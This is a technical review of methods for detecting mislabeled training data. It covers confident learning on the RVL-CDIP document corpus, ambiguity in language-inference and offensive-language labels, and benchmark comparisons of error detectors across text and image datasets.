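Error rates ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. About half of the problem letters fitted no category, and nearly all the rest belonged in another one. The reviewers relabelled 3,878 letters, 3,253 (84%) of them as memos, but moved only 92 pages from memo to letter. Errors were more balanced between other pairs, such as invoice and budget, where the reviewers moved 1,846 pages from invoice to budget and 1,499 from budget to invoice.

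Another team might have drawn some of the boundaries differently. In their definitions, Larson and Leach describe the line between letters and memos as often unclear. If all 3,253 of those pages counted as correct, the error rate for letters would fall from 31% to 18%, but the rate for the whole dataset would fall only from 10.5% to 9.7%. The review probably missed more errors than it wrongly reported, because the project lead rechecked every label that a student rejected but only some that a student accepted.

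### What confident learning found

Larson and Leach ran the cleanlab library with its default settings on the 40,000 test pages. The review had found 1,166 of these pages wrong, 2,511 unknown, 640 mixed and 402 unsettled. All 4,719 of them, or 11.8% of the test pages, count as mislabeled in the evaluation.

The probabilities came from eleven networks trained only on the separate training pages, so every prediction was out-of-sample. Seven of the networks take only the page image as input, and BERT and RoBERTa take only the text. LayoutLM takes the text and the position of each word, and LayoutLMv3 takes both of these and the image. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows the share of the 4,719 most suspicious pages that had a wrong label.

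| Model | Agreement with given labels | Recall | Precision | Pages flagged | Estimated noise rate | Wrong among the top 4,719 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.3 | 17.8 | 39.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 37.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 89.2 | 22.6 | 40.4 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 38.1 |
| SqueezeNet | 88.7 | 16.4 | 44.9 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 39.9 |
| VGG-16 | 91.3 | 22.8 | 42.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 38.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.9 | 21.5 | 44.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 39.6 |
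| ResNeXt-50 | 91.3 | 20.3 | 44.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 39.5 |
| DiT | 92.8 | 15.8 | 47.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
| BERT | 92.3 | 22.5 | 47.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 35.7 |
| RoBERTa | 92.5 | 22.1 | 51.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 38.5 |
| LayoutLM | 93.4 | 20.6 | 52.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 | 10.5 | 57.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 39.1 |

Confident learning estimated a noise rate two to six times too low, and it found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels with every model. The library's three other confident-learning filters found 8.6% to 25.4% of them, and the paper reports no precision for these filters. Plain disagreement found more, 23.5% to 38.4%, with a precision of 38.3% to 53.3%.

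Some of the misses are to be expected, because a mixed page whose label is one of two good ones is hard for a detector to flag. But such pages explain only a small part of the result. Even if all of the best model's correct flags had fallen on pages that were neither mixed nor unsettled, it would have found only 29% of the wrong labels on those pages.

The rankings were more useful than the flags. Someone who read the 4,719 most suspicious pages would still miss most of the wrong labels, but would find 35% to 40% of them, about three times as many as in the same number of pages chosen at random.

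LayoutLMv3 predicted the given labels best and found the fewest wrong ones, which fits the argument by Reiss and colleagues that an accurate model also reproduces the errors. However, its ranking of the pages scored within one percentage point of the best, so much of its low recall comes from the cutoff, which flagged only 2.2% of the pages.

The next table gives the results by category, as percentages averaged over all eleven models.

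| Given label | Wrong labels | Pages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7 | 5.6 | 68.5 | 12.3 |
| Budget | 21.3 | 5.2 | 63.5 | 14.9 |
| Form | 16.5 | 10.6 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| Questionnaire | 15.2 | 5.9 | 55.8 | 20.1 |
| Invoice | 14.8 | 4.6 | 55.6 | 16.6 |
| Scientific report | 13.2 | 10.3 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Handwritten | 12.7 | 3.4 | 70.3 | 16.4 |
| Email | 11.1 | 0.8 | 68.9 | 5.1 |
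| Advertisement | 10.9 | 4.8 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| News article | 9.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Scientific publication | 8.3 | 4.0 | 45.1 | 21.6 |
| Memo | 8.1 | 3.6 | 49.6 | 21.5 |
| Presentation | 6.3 | 9.0 | 29.3 | 40.2 |
| File folder | 5.7 | 1.9 | 55.0 | 16.6 |
| Specification | 3.4 | 3.5 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| Resume | 1.5 | 1.6 | 39.1 | 32.0 |

Letters had the most wrong labels, and confident learning found only one in eight of them. It did worst on emails, where it found one in twenty. Its precision for letters was high, at 69%, but 31% of all letters have a wrong label, so a flag only roughly doubles the chance of an error. For a resume, a flag raises that chance from 1.5% to 39%.

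### How a classifier learns the wrong label

An invented example shows how this can happen. Press releases appear in RVL-CDIP under both news article and presentation, more often the latter. Suppose a smaller dataset has guidelines that make every press release a news article, but annotators labelled most of them presentation:

| Kind of page | True label | Labelled news article | Labelled presentation |
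|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper clipping | News article | 970 | 0 |
| Press release | News article | 30 | 70 |
| Slide | Presentation | 0 | 930 |

Seventy percent of the press releases are mislabelled, and a classifier that can recognise a press release will learn the wrong label from that group. The problem is not apparent from the figures for the two classes as a whole. All 1,000 "news article" labels are correct, as are 93% of the "presentation" labels, and 93% of the 1,070 true news articles have the right label.

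Suppose the classifier distinguishes the three kinds of page perfectly but cannot tell one press release from another. It then gives every press release a 0.70 probability of being a presentation and a 0.30 probability of being a news article, matching the frequencies of their given labels. Flagging every page whose given label differs from the predicted one would therefore flag the 30 press releases with correct labels and pass the 70 with wrong ones.

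Confident learning avoids these false alarms but also misses the errors. Its threshold for each class is the mean self-confidence, which is about 0.98 in both classes, and none of the 100 press releases reaches either threshold. The method therefore leaves them all uncounted, flags nothing and estimates a noise rate of zero, although 3.5% of the labels are wrong.

A ranking by self-confidence puts the 30 correct labels first, at 0.30, and the 70 wrong ones next, at 0.70. Every other page has a self-confidence of 1. Someone who reads the first 70 pages will find 40 errors, and someone who reads the first 100 will find all 70. A real dataset would have many other difficult pages mixed in with the press releases, but the example shows why a ranking can reach errors that a cutoff excludes.

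Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem. If the data is split into ten parts, each training set still has about 90 press releases, about 63 of them labelled presentation. The classifier learns the same 0.70 probability for that label and applies it to the ten press releases it hasn't seen. Methods that record the course of training have the same difficulty, because the network fits the majority label first and takes longer to fit the minority of examples with correct labels.

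Out-of-sample prediction is also weaker in RVL-CDIP because about 35% of the test pages have a near-copy among the training pages, such as the same form filled in with different details. The share is 48% among the test pages that the reviewers relabelled. If the near-copy has the same wrong label, the model has in effect been trained on the test page and its error.

### Signs of this in the trained models

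RVL-CDIP contains hundreds of copies of a page with only a notice that the image is not available online. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, 375 of them labelled advertisement. The test set includes 54 such pages, and the reviewers decided that no category fits them. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted advertisement for all 54 pages. A check that flags a page when the predicted label differs from the given one would therefore miss the 43 pages labelled advertisement. It would flag the other 11 but suggest advertisement, which is also wrong.

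Pages outside the label set were generally not much harder to find than pages with wrong labels that the reviewers could correct. Depending on the model, confident learning found 10% to 22% of the first group and 11% to 26% of the second.

Predictions on the 1,166 relabelled test pages show that the models had learned to reproduce many of the wrong labels. LayoutLMv3 predicted the original, wrong label for 75.8% of the pages and the corrected label for 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word counts predicted the original label for 56.8% and the corrected one for 34.6%. LayoutLMv3 and Donut, another document model, had the highest scores on the original labels and were the only models trained on the corpus whose scores fell when Larson and Leach corrected the test labels.

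A wrong label can be predictable even when nothing in the document's content supports it. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped identification numbers on about 92% of the pages. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label, so a classifier that uses only these numbers is 69% accurate. When Larson and Leach erased the numbers from the test pages, the image models' agreement with the given labels fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on the unknown, mixed and unsettled pages, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. The models had used the numbers mainly to reproduce labels that the page's content didn't justify.

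These recurring errors also reduced accuracy on documents from outside the corpus. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 newer documents from other sources, including 176 handwritten pages. LayoutLMv3 recognised between 16% and 31% of the handwritten pages after training on the original labels, and 93% after training on the corrected ones.

### Similar failures in clothing photographs and news text

Larson and Leach caution that their conclusion about confident learning rests on a single corpus. Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs in 14 classes, is a more extreme case. Pickler and colleagues used the part that has both original and corrected labels, where the noise rate is 38%. In one class, 149 labels were correct and 1,185 were wrong. Most detectors did no better than chance on that class, although they worked reasonably well on the dataset as a whole. When the researchers ranked labels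 by the logit margin after training, the share missed overall was 30.5% with or without cross-validation.

In Clothing1M, wrong labels outnumber correct ones across an entire class, so anyone who checked a few dozen of its photographs would notice. The press-release errors in RVL-CDIP are harder to spot because most labels in every category are correct, and a small sample from a category may not reveal which kind of page is mislabeled.

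The news dataset CoNLL-2003 offers a closer parallel. Klie and colleagues took 293 labels that the earlier correction had identified as wrong or inconsistent, and grouped them by how many of 16 detection methods found each one. At least half of the methods found each of the 50 easy cases, at least four found each of the 78 medium ones, and fewer than four found each of the 165 hard ones. Inconsistent labels, mostly on sports teams, made up half of the easy cases and about three quarters of the hard ones. Klie and colleagues explain that these labels are so common that a model cannot learn from the given labels alone that they are wrong.

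The table shows the percentage of these cases that some of the methods found. "Plain errors" are labels that are clearly wrong, such as "organisation" for *Iberia* when it means the peninsula.

| Method | Medium inconsistencies | Hard inconsistencies | Hard plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label entropy | 63 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted discrepancy | 63 | 4 | 0 |
| Committee of random projections | 52 | 9 | 65 |
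| Neighbour entropy | 44 | 14 | 17 |
| Self-confidence | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain disagreement | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident learning | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for hard cases are low partly by definition, since a case is hard only if few methods found it. The medium cases are more informative, and the two methods that do best on them don't train a classifier. They collect every occurrence of the same name and count its labels. Label entropy measures how evenly the labels are spread, and weighted discrepancy compares the most frequent label with the least frequent one. If a city's name is labelled organisation six times and location four times, both methods flag it regardless of what a classifier would predict.

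These counts can supplement a classifier but not replace it. They found only 29% of the easy plain errors, while self-confidence found all of them. They also work only when the same name recurs, which rules out most datasets of whole texts or images. In a document collection, near-copies with different labels might serve the same purpose.

### Finding errors that the model repeats

The categories have to be defined in writing before anyone can check the labels. Without a rule for press releases, nobody can say whether a press release labelled "presentation" is wrong, and a list of flagged pages doesn't supply that rule. Writing the definitions also makes people look at the different kinds of page within each category. In RVL-CDIP, "resume" includes business cards and biographical sketches, and "advertisement" includes scripts for radio spots.

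People can then use the definitions to check a random sample. An earlier study by the same group reviewed 16,000 training pages, 1,000 from each category, and found an error rate of 8.1%, not counting pages with several valid labels. The full review of the 320,000 training pages found 9.0%. The sample's estimate was therefore within a percentage point of the full review's, while confident learning's estimates for the test pages were six to ten points too low.

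The gap between the sample and the full review was still larger than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that some patterns become visible only after a reviewer has seen many pages. They had to review enough of both categories before they noticed that press releases were more common under "presentation". The group's growing familiarity with the corpus may also have contributed. A sample can show how common errors are and which kinds of page to check, but people still have to find the other pages of those kinds.

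A model trained on other data can help with that search because it hasn't learned the dataset's labeling patterns. Larson and Leach tested several such models on RVL-CDIP, but as a control for their accuracy measurements rather than to detect wrong labels. The most accurate was Jev 1.13, a model designed to choose among given options. Working from the page images and category names, it matched 72.1% of all the given labels and 79.0% of those the review had found correct. These figures imply that it disagreed with about 80% of the wrong labels, compared with 23% for LayoutLMv3 by the same calculation.

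Jev also disagreed with 21% of the correct labels, or about 7,400 pages. Only a third of its disagreements would therefore point to a wrong label, and a team would have to read about 11,000 pages, 28% of the test set, to find all the errors among them. Reading 4,719 of those pages in random order would find about 34% of the wrong labels, slightly fewer than the trained models' rankings found with the same effort. The outside model helps because it disagrees with many wrong labels that the trained models reproduce. Some of its false alarms probably come from the category names, since the word "presentation" doesn't suggest a press release.

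## Correct labels that look wrong in language inference data

Classifiers give many correct labels a low probability, just as the ones trained on RVL-CDIP gave many wrong labels a high one. This can happen when an item is hard, is of a rare kind, or can reasonably be read in more than one way. A detector that ranks labels by self-confidence puts these correct labels near the top of its list, among the real errors.

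Correct labels that look wrong have been studied most closely in natural language inference, where many items have more than one defensible label. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

### One score with four possible causes

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.3 to the given label of each of these invented items, and 0.6 to one other label:

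| Cause | First sentence | Second sentence | Given label | Most probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Every shop was closed. | One shop was open. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Hard item | At least 12 of the 20 members voted against. | At most eight members voted in favour. | Entailment | Neutral |
| Rare item | The batsman was out for a duck. | The batsman scored no runs. | Entailment | Neutral |
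| Ambiguous item | Some of the guests left early. | Some of the guests stayed. | Neutral | Entailment |

Only the label about the shops is wrong. The item about the vote requires a subtraction that the classifier may not do reliably. The training data may contain few sentences about cricket. The item about the guests has two defensible labels. In strict logic, "some" doesn't rule out "all", so the label is neutral, but in conversation "some left" suggests that others stayed.

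All four labels have a loss of 1.2 and a logit margin of −0.7, so those scores can't distinguish the causes either, but other evidence might. A stronger model would probably assign a higher probability to the correct label in the vote example, and training on more cricket sentences would probably do the same for the batsman example. Asking more people to label the guests example would show that they disagree.

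Changes in a network's predictions during training can also separate some hard items from wrong labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* uses these changes and includes a test on CIFAR-10 images with human labels. The test looked at images with an average loss above 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3. For correctly labelled dogs in this group, the probability of dog rose faster than that of any other class. For cats labelled dog, the probability of cat rose slightly faster than that of dog. This comparison assumes that each image has one true class. If two labels are defensible, a faster rise for one doesn't make the other wrong.

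### Asking annotators whether they stand by their labels

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to give reasons for their labels and later to judge those reasons, in order to separate errors from reasonable disagreement. They took 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, an earlier dataset in which 100 crowd workers labeled each item. ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed, so ambiguous items are much more common in it than in an ordinary dataset.

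In the first round, four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 reasons for 878 different labels, counting a label once per pair even if several annotators chose it. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgments in total.

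A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it later approved their own reason for it. This definition is strict. In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and both later approved that reason. Another chose contradiction but later rejected their own reason, so contradiction counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators found the reason acceptable.

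By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. The rate was 25% for contradiction, 20% for entailment and 6% for neutral. If a majority of the other annotators had decided instead, 236 labels (27%) would have counted as errors. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the errors, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes that the annotators themselves recognised.

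### How well detectors, language models and people found the errors

The researchers then ranked the 878 labels in several ways. Two methods use records from training a small language model on these labels. One ranks the labels by their mean probability, a measure from data maps. The other, metadata archaeology, compares each label's losses over time with those of labels already known to be right or wrong. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate how likely each of the annotators' reasons was to make sense.

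| Ranking by | Uses the written reasons | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 0.147 | 15 |
| Metadata archaeology | No | 0.177 | 18 |
| Mean probability during training | No | 0.228 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.176 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.313 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | No | 0.325 | 35 |
| Number of the four annotators who chose the label | No | 0.408 | 42 |
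| Approvals from the other annotators | Yes | 0.465 | 47 |

The comparison gives GPT-4 an advantage over the training-based methods, because only GPT-4 was given the reasons and the other methods had just 500 sentence pairs to learn from. Counting the annotators who chose a label also has an advantage by definition. A label is an error only if everyone who chose it rejects it, so a single rejection is enough when the label has one supporter but not when it has four.

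The classifier's scores still helped when combined with the annotators' choices. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many annotators had chosen them and broke ties by mean probability, average precision rose to 0.504, the best result in the study.

Most of the false alarms were valid labels on ambiguous pairs, meaning pairs with more than one valid label. GPT-4's top 100 contained 46 errors and at most 11 correct labels on unambiguous pairs, so at least 43 labels came from ambiguous pairs. The training-based methods had more correct labels on unambiguous pairs in their top 100, between 18 and 30 on average, so they mistook hard items as well as ambiguous ones for errors.

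### Later tests with other models

GPT-4 relied on human-written reasons, which most datasets lack. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had language models write the reasons too. Each model wrote reasons for every possible label of the same 500 pairs and then scored them from 0 to 1. The best of the four open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an average precision of 0.268 when its input included the reasons from all four. That is a little better than mean probability during training and worse than GPT-4 with human reasons. The two smallest models performed close to chance.

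The researchers also tested whether removing the errors helps a classifier learn how people's opinions divide. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on different versions of the labels and compared the predictions with the votes of 100 crowd workers on other sentence pairs. They used F1 and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower when the predicted shares of the labels are closer to the crowd's.

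| Labels used for training | BERT, F1 | BERT, divergence | RoBERTa, F1 | RoBERTa, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Without those the annotators rejected | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Without those Llama 3.3 70B rejected | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Removing the labels that annotators had rejected made both measures worse. This may be because many other people would still choose those labels, like contradiction in the preprint example. Removing the labels that language models rejected raised F1 in all 24 combinations of models and settings, but it also made the divergence higher, and so worse, in 23 of them. Zuo and colleagues emphasise the gain in F1, but the divergence matters more to a user who wants to know how opinions divide.

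*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyzes the first study's data and supports the distinction between disagreeing with others and making a mistake. Labels on ambiguous items were much more likely to differ from the consensus, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on those items. Errors defined as departures from the consensus varied more between items than between annotators, whereas nearly all of the measured variation in errors defined as self-rejected labels was between annotators.

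The same study proposes testing whether a task has one shared truth by looking at who approves whose labels. If some items confuse everyone and the annotators otherwise judge alike, it is reasonable to assume a single truth. If certain pairs of annotators consistently approve each other's reasons, they may be reading the task differently from the rest. The sentence pairs showed both patterns, and the researchers concluded that individual truths fitted better. The evidence is weak because there were only four annotators, and the researchers acknowledge that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or training.

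More recent models may also overlook ambiguity. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three of the researchers reviewed 127 questions that models had apparently got wrong. They judged 15.7% badly annotated or ambiguous by majority vote. The reported figures are 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap may be partly due to sampling. The researchers deliberately included more of the questions that a model had flagged, and neither model's figure corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 127, so those figures may come from a different set.

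### Minority labels in offensive-language data

People can usually use logic to argue about the label of a sentence pair, but whether a post is offensive depends more on the reader. Many datasets still keep only the majority's label. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on majority labels in three collections of social media posts and recorded the mean probability it assigned to each post's label during training. The probability was lower for posts that annotators had disagreed about more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45. A detector based on data maps would therefore flag many posts just because people disagree about them.

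The researchers then trained a model called DisCo to predict each annotator's label. Its input is a post and the identity of an annotator, so it can predict "offensive" for one person and "not offensive" for another. Over each whole dataset, DisCo still gave minority labels a lower probability than majority ones. But in all three datasets, it gave minority labels the higher probability on posts where the first classifier had given the majority label a probability below 0.5.

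Anand and colleagues conclude that low confidence doesn't make a post useless for training and that individual labels contain information a majority vote discards. The reversal partly results from how they selected the posts. With two possible labels, a probability below 0.5 for the majority label means one above 0.5 for the minority label, and a second model trained on similar posts is likely to give the minority label the higher probability too. The researchers also thought many of the majority labels in their examples were wrong, including "not offensive" for a joke about a church shooting. In those cases, flagging the majority label would have been correct.

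Modelling individual annotators also requires enough data from each one. In two of the collections, annotators had labelled an average of 64 and 479 posts, and DisCo often learned to predict both labels for a disputed post with high probability. In the third, annotators had labelled an average of 17 posts, and DisCo learned to predict only one label with high probability for more than 75% of disputed posts, and several for only about 12%.

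*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal, 42.6% of all annotator disagreement is over whether a post is hateful or offensive. The study attributes this to annotators setting different thresholds for hatred, so a majority vote adopts one group's threshold and drops the other's.

Filtering out whole annotators can have a similar effect. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways to find people who answer carelessly to earn money quickly. They used a set of safety ratings, in which 15% of annotators were known to be careless, and a survey of crowd workers, in which 19% were. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed with the rest. Most careless annotators had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended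 to repeat one answer, while honest annotators varied more. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. With every filter, removing more than that moved the average label further from the honest annotators' average.

### Estimating how many mistakes come from the task

When a language model checks or assigns labels, some of its disagreements with the given labels come from its own limitations and some from ambiguity in the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate the two shares. A few people who didn't help to create the reference labels do the same task with the same instructions. If *H* is their error rate and *M* is the model's, the part of the model's error rate due to the task is

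task-driven error = *M* × *H* ÷ (*H* + *M*)

If people are wrong on 20% of items and the model on 30%, the formula attributes 12 percentage points of the model's error rate to the task and the remaining 18 to the model. The calculation treats small and large errors separately. On a four-point scale, an answer one step from the reference label suggests an unclear boundary between neighbouring categories, while an answer two or more steps away suggests a misunderstanding of what the scale measures.

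Xu and colleagues tried this on four education tasks, such as rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. For each task, two graduate students labelled 40 items. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on every task, but the task-driven part of the error differed by less than one percentage point between the two models. Better prompts also mainly reduced the model-driven part. The researchers take this as evidence that better models and prompts can't overcome the limit set by the task-driven part.

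The formula makes the estimate fairly stable, however. If people are wrong on 10% of items and a new model cuts the error rate from 40% to 20%, the task-driven part falls only from 8% to 6.7%, while the model's part falls from 32% to 13.3%. The formula uses only overall error rates, so the result is the same whether the model and the people fail on the same items or on different ones. A team can use it to see that a task may be ambiguous, but not to tell which flagged labels are ambiguous and which are wrong.

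### Whether to review, remove or keep flagged items

The value of a flag depends on what is done with it. Researchers who regard flags on ambiguous items as useful, such as Klie and colleagues, usually expect a person to review them. In the inference study, at least 89 of the top 100 labels flagged by GPT-4 were either errors or labels on ambiguous pairs. A team could use nearly all of these flags to clarify its guidelines or record several valid labels for a pair, but deleting all 100 labels would remove 54 valid ones.

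There is good evidence for removing flagged labels automatically when each item has one true label and correct examples are plentiful. Li and colleagues removed the images whose labels were flagged by their audit of a trained network, then trained again. Test accuracy rose in all 22 settings with noisy image labels, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random changed it by less than two points. On datasets with clean labels, removing flagged images changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The images were photographs of objects, animals and dishes, mostly in classes of similar size, so the results provide little evidence about labels that record opinions or about rare classes.

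The objection to removal is strongest for subjective tasks. If a team removes minority labels or changes them to match the majority, the data no longer show that people disagreed. Zuo and colleagues warn that their method could marginalise minority perspectives this way, and suggest keeping labels with low scores as ambiguous cases for further review. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* recommends clarifying confusing items and improving the instructions where it is reasonable to assume one truth. Where annotators have consistently different views, it recommends collecting more information about them, training on the spread of labels and comparing the model's predictions with that spread.

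Correct labels in rare classes can look wrong even when every item has one true label. *CARE* (2026), a paper on noisy datasets with very unequal classes, explains that a network has fewer examples of a rare class, so it tends to give correct labels in that class lower probabilities. A single probability cutoff for all classes then rejects many valid items in rare classes while keeping wrong labels that the network predicts confidently in common ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering might remove a minority class entirely.

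*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for training on noisy labels across seven sets of medical images. The methods did much worse when errors were frequent or came from real annotation. Unequal class sizes also affected the methods that select probably correct labels for training.

Ma and colleagues propose a separate cutoff for each class. Their method improved results on datasets with real errors, but it also included other changes to training, so the gain may not come from the cutoffs alone. Exempting rare classes from filtering instead would be risky because, according to *CARE*, they typically have a higher noise rate.

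Separate cutoffs for each class can't protect a rare group within a common class. In the Waterbirds image dataset, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Only 184 of the 3,682 landbirds in the training set appear on water, and their labels are correct. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a signal for finding such exceptions, rather than label errors. It flagged about 70% of the birds on the unusual background, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The method gives flagged images more weight in a second round of training instead of removing them, so a false alarm only gives an ordinary image extra weight. Deleting the flagged images would remove most of the examples from which a network could learn that a landbird can appear on water.

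## What happens when the methods are compared on the same data

Researchers who propose a detector usually compare it with only one or two others, often on a new dataset of their own. Two studies ran the same tests on many detectors. Klie and colleagues used text, and Pickler and colleagues used images and tables of measurements. Simple scores did well in both studies, but the findings on cross-validation conflict.

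### Eighteen methods on nine text datasets

In a 2022 paper, Klie and colleagues tested 18 methods from the previous 25 years using nine datasets. Three datasets had artificial errors: requests to a travel service, sentences from film reviews, and words labelled by part of speech. The other six had human errors: the IMDB film reviews, the names in CoNLL-2003, tweets with part-of-speech labels, and three sets of phrases that crowd workers had labelled in texts about companies, flights and currencies. The share of wrong labels in these six ranged from 2% to 24%.

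The table shows F1 for methods that flag labels and average precision for methods that rank them, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The columns for artificial and real errors are plain averages. The last column is the harmonic mean over all nine datasets, which falls sharply if a method fails on any one of them.

| Method | Measure | Artificial errors | Real errors | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
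| Plain disagreement with one model | F1 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Combined repeat predictions of one model | F1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Majority of several models | F1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Confident learning | F1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Committee of random projections | F1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Self-confidence | Average precision | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Combined ranks from three scores | Average precision | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
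| Mean probability during training | Average precision | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Gap between the two most probable labels | Average precision | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Random ranking | Average precision | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Plain disagreement, the simplest way to flag labels, had the best overall F1. Self-confidence matched a method that adds up the ranks from three scores and takes much longer to run. Confident learning was the best flagging method on the part-of-speech labels with artificial errors, scoring 0.80, but was behind plain disagreement on most of the other datasets. The scores that use distances in feature space were near the bottom.

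More elaborate methods did have an advantage on datasets that label whole texts. One of them trains the network on a schedule that repeats difficult items more often, and treats the items that stay difficult as suspicious. Its harmonic mean over the three whole-text datasets was 0.46, compared with 0.36 for self-confidence. The method can't be used to check the labels of single words or names, because the network trains on whole sentences.

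The gap between the two most probable labels did badly because it ignores the given label. In the *Durban* example, the two highest probabilities were 91% and 4.5%, a large gap, so the wrong label "person" would look correct. The logit margin avoids this problem because it takes the given label into account.

On average, artificial errors seem easier to find than real ones, but the two groups of datasets also involve different tasks. Self-confidence scored only 0.27 on the film-review sentences, whose errors were artificial, but about 0.70 on the real errors in the texts about flights and currencies.

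A test that Klie and colleagues ran to choose their settings gives a better comparison. They randomly flipped 5% of the labels in the corrected version of CoNLL-2003. Self-confidence had an average precision of 0.88 on these flipped labels and 0.17 on the corpus's real errors, which were about as common. Mean probability during training had an average precision of 0.96 on the flipped labels and 0.14 on the real errors.

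Some of this difference arises because the list of real errors was incomplete, so a detector got no credit for finding an unlisted one. Rücker and Akbik later changed another 3.4% of the labels. If all of those were errors, and a detector mixed them evenly with the 4.8% already listed and ranked both groups ahead of every correct label, its average precision would still be about 0.58. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as the recurring mistakes with sports teams.

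### Missed errors in images and tables

Pickler and colleagues tested detectors in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tabular data such as fetal heart measurements and card payments. Thirteen settings had artificial errors and four had real ones. The researchers treated each detector as a combination of three choices: whether to use in-sample or out-of-sample predictions, how to measure disagreement with the given label, and how to combine the results from different epochs.

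The table gives the missed share as a percentage for six of the image settings. The percentage in each heading is the noise rate. Food-101N contains photographs of dishes, and Clothing1M is the set of clothing photographs in which one class has mostly wrong labels. The confident-learning results use cross-validation, and the others are in-sample.

| Score | CIFAR-100, uniform flips (20%) | CIFAR-100, pair flips (20%) | CIFAR-10, human errors (9%) | CIFAR-10, human errors (40%) | Clothing1M (38%) | Food-101N (19%) |
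|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, last epoch | 12.6 | 49.3 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Logit margin, last epoch | 15.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 30.5 | 46.2 |
| Mean loss | 9.8 | 47.1 | 26.3 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| Mean logit margin | 9.0 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Mean probability | 9.8 | 41.4 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Share of epochs with a different prediction | 12.5 | 17.7 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
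| Margin of averaged probabilities | 9.5 | 17.7 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Confident learning, default count | 39.6 | 44.6 | 52.5 | 27.8 | 41.6 | 66.3 |
| Confident learning, prune by class | 13.7 | 63.1 | 37.4 | 16.5 | 38.4 | 44.7 |

The ranking of the methods depends on how the errors are structured. With uniform flips in CIFAR-100, the loss at the last epoch missed only three percentage points more of the errors than the margin of averaged probabilities did. With pair flips at the same noise rate, the loss missed nearly half of the errors, while the margin missed fewer than a fifth.

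To see why, suppose a network has learned the noise rates in CIFAR-100 exactly. With 20% uniform flips, it gives each wrong label a probability of 0.2 ÷ 99, or about 0.002, for a loss of 6.2. With 20% pair flips, it gives the wrong label 0.2, for a loss of only 1.6. A correct label on a difficult photograph can have the same loss if the network gives it 0.2 and spreads the rest over many classes.

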